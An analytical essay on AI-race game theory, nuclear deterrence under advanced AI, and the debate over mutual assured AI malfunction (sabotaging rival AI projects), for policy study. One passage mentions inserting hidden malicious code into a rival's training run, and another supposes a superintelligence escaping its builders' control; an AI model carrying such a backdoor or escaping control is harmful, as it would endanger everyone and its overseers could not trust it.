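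Leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: SpV − (1 − p)D

A state deploys when leading is worth more than following. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − p)D, appears in both payoffs and cancels out, so the size of the disaster does not affect the decision. The state deploys once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)p).

Suppose I = 10, p = 0.8, D = 200 and the winner takes everything, so S = 0. Each state is willing to deploy once V passes 12.5. But the leader's own expected payoff is negative until V reaches (10 + 0.2 × 200)/0.8 = 62.5. Between 12.5 and 62.5, both states would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather deploy than let the other do it. Tan calls this range the suicide region. If D rises to 1,000, the upper limit moves to 262.5 and the lower limit stays at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

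He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A state considering a first strike compares it with waiting, which he values at zero because a state that waits survives. The strike pays only if its value exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − p)D)/p

where p is now the chance that the strike succeeds and D is the cost of retaliation. With the same numbers, the threshold is 62.5, and it rises to 262.5 when D is 1,000. If the enemy has a secure second strike and p falls to 0.1, the threshold goes up to 9,100. Nuclear deterrence therefore becomes stronger as retaliation becomes more certain and more destructive.

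The nuclear threshold has the same formula as the upper limit of the suicide region when S = 0. The two cases differ in the value of waiting. Tan assumes that a nuclear power that waits gets peace, while an AI power that waits gets its rival's equally unsafe AGI. A nuclear power that was certain its enemy was about to strike would expect destruction if it waited, so most of D would cancel out, as it does in the AI case. An AI power that was confident its rival would hold back would compare the payoff from deploying with zero, and would wait until V reached 62.5. Tan's result therefore depends less on the nature of AI than on what each state expects the other to do.

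This also explains why RAND finds that high risk favours cooperation and Tan finds that it doesn't. In RAND's table, c appears in every cell except the one where both countries keep to their normal pace. If country 2 is already accelerating, country 1 incurs c whatever it does and gains 1.6 by accelerating, so c cancels out of its choice, as it does in Tan's model. RAND's countries choose at the outset, when restraint by both can still avoid c, whereas Tan's states choose at the end, when a rival will deploy if they don't. Tan gives much the same explanation, saying that RAND models the period before the race begins and that his own model takes the rival's acceleration as the default.

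The disagreement is then largely about whether the race has already started. Tan thinks it has. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), thought it hadn't. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but find that certainty implausible, partly because a state's own conduct affects what its rival does. Even if Tan is right, the two countries in RAND's table could still agree to slow down together. Each would then get 6, instead of the 6 − c it gets when both accelerate, so the gain from a deal grows with the risk.

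Tan also predicts that "warning shots" (disasters short of extinction) won't slow the race. His formula supports this only if a warning shot changes beliefs about D alone. An accident might also lower governments' estimates of p, the probability that AGI is safe, and p does not cancel. In the example, a fall in p from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the lower threshold from 12.5 to 50. This would still not restrain a state that values AGI at far more than 50.

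### The assumptions behind the results

**Equal safety.** D, the damage from a catastrophe, cancels out completely only if both states would deploy equally safe systems. Tan considers a state that believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, with, for example, a 0.8 chance of being safe against 0.7. With D = 200, getting there first reduces the expected damage by 20, which is more than the deployment cost of 10, so this state would deploy even an AGI that was worth nothing to it. A greater fear of catastrophe makes it race harder. Tan finds this reasoning among the heads of AI companies, several of whom justify competing by saying that others would be less careful. A state that thought its rival's system was safer by the same margin would wait until V, the value of AGI to it, reached 37.5, or longer if D were larger.

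Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the others completely. If they are right, the pressure to race is much weaker. In the example of RAND's game, raising the second mover's payoff from 2 to 7 lowers the switching point from 1.6 to 0.6, so a cost of 1 is enough to make restraint stable. In Tan's example, giving the follower a quarter of the value doubles the lower threshold to 25, and with equal shares neither state would ever deploy just to get ahead of the other. Tan therefore proposes that the winner commit to sharing the prize. In the same example, giving the follower 44 per cent would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two states together.

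Jeffrey Ding's work on how technologies spread gives some support to those who doubt that the winner of the AI race takes all, but governments act on what they believe winning would bring. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that the leader in AI would rule the world, and the American AI Action Plan of 2025 called it imperative that the United States and its allies win the race. If governments believe that the winner takes all, the equilibrium would be the same whether or not they are right.

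RAND's model assumes identical countries that want the same thing equally badly. Abraham and colleagues point to evidence that the United States may concentrate more on the most advanced models and China more on spreading AI through its economy. A country that cares mainly about adoption would have a smaller gap between A and B, and so less reason to accelerate. Unequal rivals can also make bargains that equal ones can't. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models one in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact is self-enforcing, but when the rewards of leadership are high, it works only if the gap between leader and laggard falls within a certain range.

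Abraham and colleagues assume that countries guide their companies' choices about speed. The American government is not the main builder of AI, so a deal between Washington and Beijing would not by itself slow a company racing domestic competitors. Tan expects his cancellation to hold with more players, because each would suffer the same disaster whoever caused it.

The clearest evidence for the assumption that racers gain speed at the expense of safety is from companies. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people, after both its leaders resigned. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite reports that the company never gave the team the fifth of its secured compute that it had promised. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need powerful models, both to study and as assistants, so slowing AI development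 would also slow their work. If that is largely true, Armstrong's score of capability minus safety is too simple, and a faster race would not always be more dangerous.

States that fear losing the race may sabotage their rivals as well as speed up their own work. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, models the United States and China as players that can sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium in the basic game is mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or preemptive strikes makes the contest even less stable. Cooperation on nonproliferation becomes possible when Root adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems. Unlike the risk in Tan's model, these risks need not cancel out, because a state that holds back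 could reduce the total even while its rival continues.

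## Mutual vulnerability with nuclear weapons and with AI

In Tan's comparison, a nuclear power can wait in peace because an attacker would bring about its own destruction. Strategists call the underlying condition mutual vulnerability, in which both sides know that each can destroy the other, whoever strikes first. Enough of each side's forces must survive a surprise attack, and no defence may limit the damage they then do to a level the attacker could accept. Both governments must know this, because a retaliatory force can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about it.

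Two countries can be mutually vulnerable even if one has far more weapons. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea and 14 times its population, but can't safely invade it. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, uses this example in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Before 1945, a country that small would have needed a powerful ally to resist a determined major power.

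Deterrence is also unstable if each side can destroy both the other's society and its retaliatory forces by attacking first. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, compared this situation to a Western gun duel, in which the only reasonable hope of survival is to shoot first. He did much to distinguish the ability to strike first from the ability to strike back after an attack.

### Why owning the bomb was not enough

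Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that deterrence between two nuclear powers would take "sustained intelligent effort". Most Western commentators in the late 1950s thought it was automatic, as with two scorpions in a bottle. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that attacking would be folly even for a Soviet Union with 10,000 nuclear missiles facing an America with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that even if the Americans spread the bombers over ten sites, in shelters that would fail only if they were inside a bomb's crater, each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving.

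Surviving an attack was also only one of six hurdles for a retaliatory force. The force had to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through air defences, and destroy its targets despite any shelters. Polaris, the submarine-launched missile then in development, was very good at surviving but bad at receiving orders, because an enemy could jam its signals or destroy the communication centres. Shelters mattered more than most people realised. Wohlstetter estimated that killing half the people in a city of 900,000 would take five half-megaton weapons if they were unprotected and about 60 if they had good blast shelters.

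After Sputnik, the United States confused deterrence with matching Soviet missiles and decided to station Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union was close enough to destroy them with little warning, so they added little to the ability to retaliate. But they would have been quite useful for a surprise attack, and Wohlstetter warned that such weapons tend to provoke war instead of deterring it.

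He overestimated the immediate danger, because the Soviet Union was not ahead in missiles. His account of what retaliation requires has held up better, and it still takes work to ensure that nuclear forces can survive an attack. Peck (2026) reports in *US Navy fears ballistic missile subs can be hit by drones* that the navy is looking for better ways to protect its missile submarines and the shore bases that support them.

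### Could AI end nuclear vulnerability?

An attacker could escape retaliation by destroying all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once (a "splendid first strike"), by disabling the systems that order their use, or by shooting down whatever the enemy launched. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed these options in a 2026 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

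Fearon argues that even superintelligence is unlikely to make a splendid first strike reliable. Such a strike has to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers, silos and hidden warheads almost simultaneously, through thousands of steps that all depend on hardware and people working as planned. Nobody can rehearse it against the actual enemy, so any estimate of the odds would come from simulations that rely on many assumptions.

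Suppose an attacker has to destroy ten submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and has a 95 per cent chance against each submarine and a 99 per cent chance against each launcher. If each attack succeeds or fails independently, the attacker destroys every target only 22 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ × 0.99¹⁰⁰), and on average 1.5 targets survive. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If one AI system guided every attack, the attacks would tend to succeed or fail together, and the odds would depend mostly on whether an untested system worked.

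Moving submarines sometimes leave wakes that radar satellites can detect, and Pimpale thinks laser satellites could find even stationary submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Satellites would see submarines only intermittently, so underwater drones would have to follow them. Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution says "basic problems of physics" limit how far and fast such drones can travel and how much they can communicate (O'Connor, *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, 2026). The US Navy's large Orca drone is about five years late. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) concludes that the seas are, for now, far from transparent. If they became transparent, Fearon notes, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

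The other side has some historical support. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits to reach the open ocean. This never brought the US close to a splendid first strike, but the Soviet Union did struggle for years to hide some of its nuclear forces.

**Mobile launchers.** Russia and China carry some of their missiles on trucks. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and AI could search them for launchers. The countermeasures are cheap, and include nets over roads, decoy trucks and faster driving. But Winter-Levy points out that rivals might not notice a breakthrough in software that reads existing images, whereas they would notice new sensors spread across an ocean. A state could therefore lose its second-strike capability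 without knowing it, and see no reason to take countermeasures.

**Command systems.** Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that autonomous weapons could knock out command posts and nuclear weapons unusually quickly. AI could also break into command networks, which Winter-Levy considers the most plausible form of attack and the hardest to assess. Fearon proposes isolating these networks from the outside world much more rigorously. An attacker can't test its malware on the real target without risking discovery, and the defender could take the intrusion for the start of a nuclear war. Cutting communications may not stop retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters that may instruct their commanders to launch if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leadership was dead.

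**Missile defence.** A defender has less than 30 minutes to track and hit possibly hundreds of missiles, along with decoys that cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could help distinguish warheads from decoys and design better interceptors. But even a perfect shield against missiles would not stop nuclear weapons delivered in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a very long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo, and Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities, perhaps by the same routes as drugs.

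Pimpale thinks arguments like these treat a financial limit as a physical one. He compares offence and defence using the cost-exchange ratio, which sets the price of a weapon against what the other side must spend to counter it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, defence is hopeless, but at $100,000 per interceptor defence wins. Much of the cost of aerospace hardware is engineering, testing and paperwork. If AI did most of that work for the leading country, its costs would fall sharply while its rival's stayed the same. More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads. This could cut the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to perhaps tens of thousands, which might make leaders less reluctant to order one.

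Pimpale's numbers don't quite support his argument about missile defence. He thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, but his example needs interceptors to become 100 times cheaper. A tenfold cut would only bring the cost of an interceptor down to that of a missile, and the other side could still add decoys. His argument is stronger for surveillance, since a single constellation of radar satellites could search for both submarines and launchers.

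### Hiding against finding

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will improve faster than nuclear states can adapt. Some countermeasures take years. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, America's next missile submarine, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that states on such schedules might not keep ahead of weaknesses that AI finds. Other countermeasures, such as decoys and netting, take far less time. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive gradual progress, but accept that a jump from subhuman to superhuman AI within weeks or months could change their conclusion. Even then, the attacker would have to turn the technology into working forces, and its leader would have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons based on an untested prediction.

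Adaptations that help a force clear Wohlstetter's hurdle of surviving an attack can make it less safe to operate in peacetime. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents, and a government that fears losing its command system may let junior officers decide to launch. Fearon accepts that restoring a weakened second strike could be costly and dangerous.

AI may also help a country hide its nuclear forces. In his Modern War Institute essay, Rehman describes underwater drones that imitate the signature of a missile submarine and fake images spliced into an enemy's satellite feed. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose work Fearon and Rehman both draw on, argues that AI could become a "fog of war machine" that keeps nuclear deterrence working. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts his view with fears of a disarming strike.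 An attacker that can't trust its sensors has good reason not to attack. But the same uncertainty makes it harder for a government to know whether its own forces are still hidden, so it may build more to be safe.

Specialists also disagree about how much retaliation is enough to deter an attack. In the classic theory of mutual assured destruction, an AI-assisted strike that destroyed 90 per cent of Russia's weapons would achieve nothing useful, because the rest could still devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured damage limitation instead, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. For a government that thinks this way, AI could affect deterrence long before it made possible a splendid first strike, which would leave the enemy unable to retaliate.

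Fearon's argument makes it very hard to see how any government could be sure of disarming a careful nuclear rival. It gives less reason to think that governments will feel safe, since the mere impression that a rival can find their weapons could undermine deterrence, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out.

### A second strike for the loser of the AI race

AI projects are vulnerable because a rival can hack, sabotage or bomb the data centres they need. The proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction relies on this threat. But the threat is to a project, whereas nuclear retaliation threatens a whole society. The threat also lasts only until the leader has trained the systems its rivals want to prevent, while a nuclear power can retaliate even after it has been attacked. Once those systems are trained, the leader can keep copies of the weights in many places and use the AI to defend them.

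A state that has lost the AI race would have a second strike only if it could still severely harm the winner, and the winner held back because it expected this. The loser's weaker AI would be unlikely to do such harm, since the winner would have better AI defending it. Stealing the winner's model might let the loser catch up, but it would not be retaliation. Tan concludes that no credible second strike exists in the AI race because the winner would dominate in every domain. This assumes that the winner's AI could also overcome the nuclear weapons its rival already has.

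Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that a state that loses the AI race but keeps its nuclear second strike could still deter an invasion, but would lose much of its power abroad. If the United States lost the race, it could credibly threaten nuclear war to protect its own territory, but probably not to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. They expect the winner to start more proxy wars and win them.

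Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling and a nuclear crisis to an auction to explain why the winner of the AI race would have limited power. In a conventional war, the stronger side can win even if it cares less. In a nuclear crisis, each side bids by accepting more risk, and the side that cares more may bid higher. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output and still can't make it give up its nuclear weapons. A much richer, AI-powered winner would also struggle to coerce any nuclear state over issues vital to that state.

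The loser's nuclear arsenal would not stop its rival from building superintelligence, because a threat to start a nuclear war over a training run is hard to believe. A threat to retaliate against attempts to disarm the loser would be more believable, since its survival would be at stake, but only if it noticed the attempts in time. The arsenal might also not stay secure, because the winner's AI would keep improving and the loser would have to protect its submarines and launchers against each new method of finding them.

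Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will find a rival's nuclear weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib doubt this but take it seriously. If the winner of the AI race disabled the loser's arsenal, it could demand tribute or annex territory, and the loser could make no comparable threat in return.

They suggest that a state that saw this coming might build a system that launches automatically unless someone regularly cancels the launch, or hide a stockpile of bombs in a remote place and threaten to detonate them there. If enough bombs went off, the resulting nuclear winter could harm the winner even if no missile got through its defences. But the loser would have to prepare these measures before losing, tell the winner about them, and keep the winner's AI from finding them. If all that worked, the loser's arsenal would not really have been disabled.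 Such systems would also greatly raise the risk of an accidental launch for everyone, including the state that built them.

The loser of an AI race would depend on the winner's restraint if it had no working second strike. The United States showed such restraint from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only nuclear power and did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders doubted that the public would tolerate an attack. The Soviet Union did not rely on that restraint and built its own bomb. A state that had lost the AI race might be unable to do the same if the winner could see what it was building and stop it.

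## The proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a plan for states to sabotage a rival's AI project while they still can, before the rival wins the AI race. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI.

The idea of attacking data centres predates MAIM. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paper *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis recalls that MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI, with air strikes on rogue data centres if necessary. MAIM, by contrast, could begin without a treaty because it relies on each state's fear of its rivals.

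### The strategy

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as a regime in which rivals respond to "any state's aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with preventive sabotage. They think MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, since each can spy on and damage the other's AI projects, and that governments would only have to make the standoff safer. They reject alternatives including a moratorium, which either side could break, and a bid for monopoly, which would invite sabotage.

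To make the standoff safer, governments would tell each other which AI projects they could not tolerate. They would spell out a series of increasingly severe responses, so that a rival could recognise a cyberattack as a warning. They would build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people, and would avoid burying or fortifying them. Inspections and checks on where chips are located would reduce the need for espionage. Hendrycks and colleagues don't rule out superintelligence forever, but they want any decision to let AI systems design their own successors to be carried out under close supervision and without competitive pressure.

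MAIM is one of three parts of the strategy and deals with states that could build superintelligence. Nonproliferation deals with terrorists and other rogue actors by keeping them from getting advanced chips and AI that could help with hacking or making viruses. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen a country's own economy and armed forces.

Deterrence and nonproliferation have conflicting security requirements. Companies that protected their models perfectly would keep out terrorists, but also the foreign spies and hackers on whom MAIM relies. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend security good enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, with less emphasis on the much harder task of stopping a superpower. Leading companies may not meet even the lower standard. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, reports that the cybersecurity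 startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking control of two employee accounts.

### The argument as premises

The case for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) has four premises. The first is that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival, whether or not the rival kept control of it. The second is that the state would notice the project in time to sabotage it. The third is that sabotage would stop the project or seriously delay it. The fourth is that the rival would believe the threat of sabotage. If all four are true, states will give up bids for dominance.

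In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Oscar Delaney reduces the argument to three claims about a scenario in which the United States leads the AI race and China resorts to sabotage. He estimates the probability of each claim, assuming the earlier ones are true. Abecassis checks MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence.

| Step in the argument | Delaney's claim | MIRI's conditions |
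|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence threatens survival | China expects to lose nearly all its power (70%) | |
| Rivals notice in time | Part of the same claim | A red line that the project must cross, and that rivals can monitor and communicate |
| Sabotage works | China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months (60%) | Credible capability |
| The threat is credible | Part of the same claim | Credible will |
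| Bids are deterred | The United States backs down (60%) | Costs that exceed the gains, and a rival that responds to costs |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent, which Delaney treats as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. By his own definitions, that chance is 42 per cent, because a six-month delay needs only the first two claims to hold, while the 25 per cent also requires the United States to back down. His calculation also leaves out the outcome that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for, in which the United States holds back for fear of sabotage and China never has to attack. The argument is still fragile, because even 80 per cent confidence in each claim would give only 51 per cent overall.

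### The threat to survival

Hendrycks and colleagues think superintelligence would be a threat whether or not the leading country kept control of it. If the country kept control, it might overwhelm other countries as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. If it lost control, the AI would endanger everyone, including the country's allies.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the leader in the AI race would dominate. China was only about six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025, and could steal American models to keep up. It could also protect its nuclear forces well enough to retain a second-strike capability.

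Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a lead of a few months could grow enormously during an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research and development. They argue that AI companies are planning for this, and that no government can base its security on the hope that the companies are wrong. A defender of the proposal, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, adds that stealing a model also maims a rival's project, because it narrows the gap.

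In early 2026 Michael Mazarr, who studies deterrence at RAND, made a broader objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries and factories make things, so many advantages would take years to matter. He sees no single moment that would allow a country to impose absolute dominance, but accepts that governments might attack anyway if they believed one was coming.

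The reply from Hendrycks and Khoja is a better argument for preparing sabotage than for carrying it out. They point out that spies and military hackers need little reason to study a rival's AI projects and prepare attacks on them, since that is their job. A 10 per cent chance that a rival will soon dominate the world would justify this work, but it is a much weaker reason to fire missiles at a nuclear power.

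### Noticing in time

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states will struggle to see how far their rivals have progressed. But even a state with excellent spies must know what to look for. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, as Wildeford and Delaney note, whereas a country could approach superintelligence by making each training run slightly larger than the last.

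Hendrycks suggests a red line (a threshold that would trigger sabotage) at the use of thousands of AI systems for fully automated AI research. MIRI's Abecassis thinks this is about the latest point at which a rival could react. Once such research begins, AI might improve too fast for anyone to respond, and companies often improve a model considerably after its main training. Moving the line earlier is hard because AI capabilities advance together. A model that is better at ordinary programming is probably also better at AI research, so an earlier line could forbid much of the progress that Hendrycks and colleagues want to allow.

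Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which leaves plenty of time for sabotage. They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian aircraft. NATO has never said exactly what would get one shot down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that NATO would never shoot.

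These examples are less reassuring than they seem because everyone can tell when a blackout has happened or a jet has crossed a border, so the uncertainty is mostly about the response. With AI, it is also unclear whether the triggering event has happened. American officials might honestly believe they had not crossed a line that Chinese officials believed they had crossed months earlier.

MIRI's essay also argues that the proposal is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can start with each state's own spies and hackers and develop into verification later. The first stage depends on how much espionage reveals, and better security at AI companies would make espionage harder.

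### Three targets for sabotage

Frontier AI currently depends on hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most laboratories have lax security and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting a project against all this would take time and money away from the race.

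Abecassis thinks sabotage would only slow a project down. Developers measure a model's performance constantly during training and can return to an earlier saved copy if something goes wrong. Malware that destroys hardware would have to spread through many types of equipment run by different organisations, and engineers could stop it by turning off the power. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. In the strategy games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but neither ever stopped the other.

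How much sabotage achieves depends on the target. Suppose a project needs T more months of computing, and an attack destroys a fraction f of its chips. If the rest can share the work perfectly and nobody replaces the losses, the delay is:

delay = Tf/(1 − f)

If a project depends on **one giant training site**, destroying it makes f equal to 1, and the project stops until its owner finds or builds another. Saved copies of the half-trained model may survive elsewhere, but the owner has nowhere to continue training it. The attacker needs to hit only one target, perhaps just its power supply, and few people will die if the site is remote. MAIM is most plausible in this case, as long as the owner has no comparable site in reserve.

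If an AI project has three months left and is spread across 300 equal sites, destroying 100 of them delays it by six weeks. Destroying 200 delays it by six months, the minimum that would satisfy Delaney's definition. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The owner might also shorten the delay by replacing lost chips with ones that were serving customers.

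Spreading a training run over hundreds of sites slows it down, however, because the sites have to exchange results constantly. If fear of sabotage persuaded a country to train this way, MAIM would have delayed its progress without an attack. Some kinds of sabotage also work regardless of the number of sites. Delaney suggests that China could insert hidden malicious code into an American training run, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the United States afraid to use its own model for military purposes.

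When a project is two weeks from success, destroying two-thirds of its chips delays it by one month, and a six-month delay requires destroying 92 per cent of them. By this stage the unfinished model might also be good enough to help defend the project. Mazarr argues that a country that can reach superintelligence before its rivals attack will be able to stop them attacking, and so defeat MAIM.

A rival that understands this has a reason to attack well before the last few weeks. Sabotage achieves more at that earlier stage, but the evidence of danger is weaker. Abecassis therefore wants much earlier red lines, such as limits on the manufacture of advanced chips or on how much compute anyone can concentrate in data centres. Rivals could monitor these limits more easily, but the limits would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if recursion proves too late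 a red line, the inspections that MAIM encourages could help states enforce earlier ones.

### Believing the threat

A country may be able to deter sabotage of its AI projects by threatening to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney take the 2018 review of American nuclear policy to mean that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war. Missile strikes would be riskier than cyberattacks. Delaney notes that China apparently can't launch long-range missiles at the United States in a way that shows they are not nuclear, so the United States might mistake a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear war.

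Training AI is also a normal commercial activity today, while bombing a data centre is an act of war. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr made a related criticism in an earlier RAND essay, calling the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, and that the pursuit of total dominance is the unilateral and coercive act. They expect norms to change once governments understand the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

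Norms could change quickly if a war had already started. Delaney thinks attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish to Chinese leaders during a conflict over Taiwan, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would itself make a Taiwan crisis more likely to become a war. Russia might have more reason than China to attack because it can't compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that countries like Russia would turn to preventive war if they lost hope of sabotaging the leader or stealing its models.

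But new norms would not stop the leader from threatening retaliation, a problem that Hendrycks and Khoja don't address. The defender who commented under Wildeford and Delaney's essay calls such a threat "effective hardening", a plausible but destabilising way to escape MAIM. The problem matters because the most believable threats of sabotage are the least effective. A covert cyberattack on a training run is easy to believe but may delay the victim by only a few weeks, while missile strikes could cause much longer delays but might start a nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who generally favour deterrence over racing, worry that AI projects could become very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage. MAIM would then depend entirely on missile threats, which they consider dangerously unstable.

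### Costs and gains

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it stops or continues and is sabotaged, so it may as well continue.

Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to a state, and that the state loses the 5 it has already spent if it stops or if sabotage destroys the project. Any chance of success then makes racing worthwhile. If the attackers also do 100 worth of damage to the rest of its economy, racing is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 49 per cent. Abecassis likewise thinks, without using numbers, that MAIM would have to threaten much more than the AI project, which would shift it from deterrence by denial to the more dangerous deterrence by punishment.

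Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be useful even if they don't stop a determined state. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. If it refused to negotiate and ignored smaller attacks, its rivals would know that it was belligerent and could consider what to do next. This claim is weaker than the original one, which predicted no bids for dominance rather than slower and more expensive ones. Knowing that a rival is belligerent is also of limited use if the only remaining option is war.

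The proposal answers this better by tying sabotage to especially risky methods, such as recursion, and leaving other AI development alone. A state that avoided those methods would keep a valuable AI industry. If that industry were worth 40 in the example, and a state that raced and was sabotaged lost it, racing would be worthwhile only with a chance of success above 28 per cent, even without wider punishment. This works only if red lines can separate risky methods from ordinary progress, which Abecassis doubts.

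A state might also misjudge its chances. Delaney expects the American public to care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. He also thinks China would probably agree to limit its own AI if it was worried enough to attack America's. But American hawks might refuse to look weak. They might also assume that China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

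### Deterrence by first attack

Mazarr says that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD" (mutual assured destruction), which relied on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation. Under MAIM, both sides stay ready to attack first, and peace depends on the fear of such an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM works by preemption rather than retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They say the parallel with mutual assured destruction is only a teaching aid, and that mutual assured destruction has worked despite strains on its assumptions. They give the same answer to Wildeford and Delaney, who list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find four missing from MAIM and three in doubt. Two of the seven, knowing who attacked and having weapons that survive to retaliate, matter much less for sabotage than for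 retaliation, but clear red lines, visibility and a high chance of success matter just as much for both.

Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), waiting is risky because a state can no longer stop a rival's project once the project succeeds. One argument for MAIM is that sabotage usually leaves the victim able to retaliate in kind, so a state that slowed its rival to get ahead could expect the same treatment. Another is that neither side would have to threaten millions of deaths.

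The RAND essay predicted that each side would watch the other's AI development with near-paranoid intensity, which could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM at least adds warnings, negotiations and inspections. This reply is persuasive if the alternative is the same race without these measures, but less so if governments could reassure each other that they will not attack.

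Under Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while investing in intelligence and keeping up in AI. The United States would also disperse, hide and harden its AI infrastructure so that nobody could gain from attacking it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends a more resilient AI ecosystem and better defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win or slow the race. Hendrycks and Khoja expect hardening to have the opposite effect, and warn that a secretive, heavily protected race would cause panic. Mazarr's plan looks safer if superintelligence comes gradually, because there is little to gain from a first attack. But a rival would most fear a hidden, well-protected project if a lead could suddenly become decisive.

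### Prediction and recommendation

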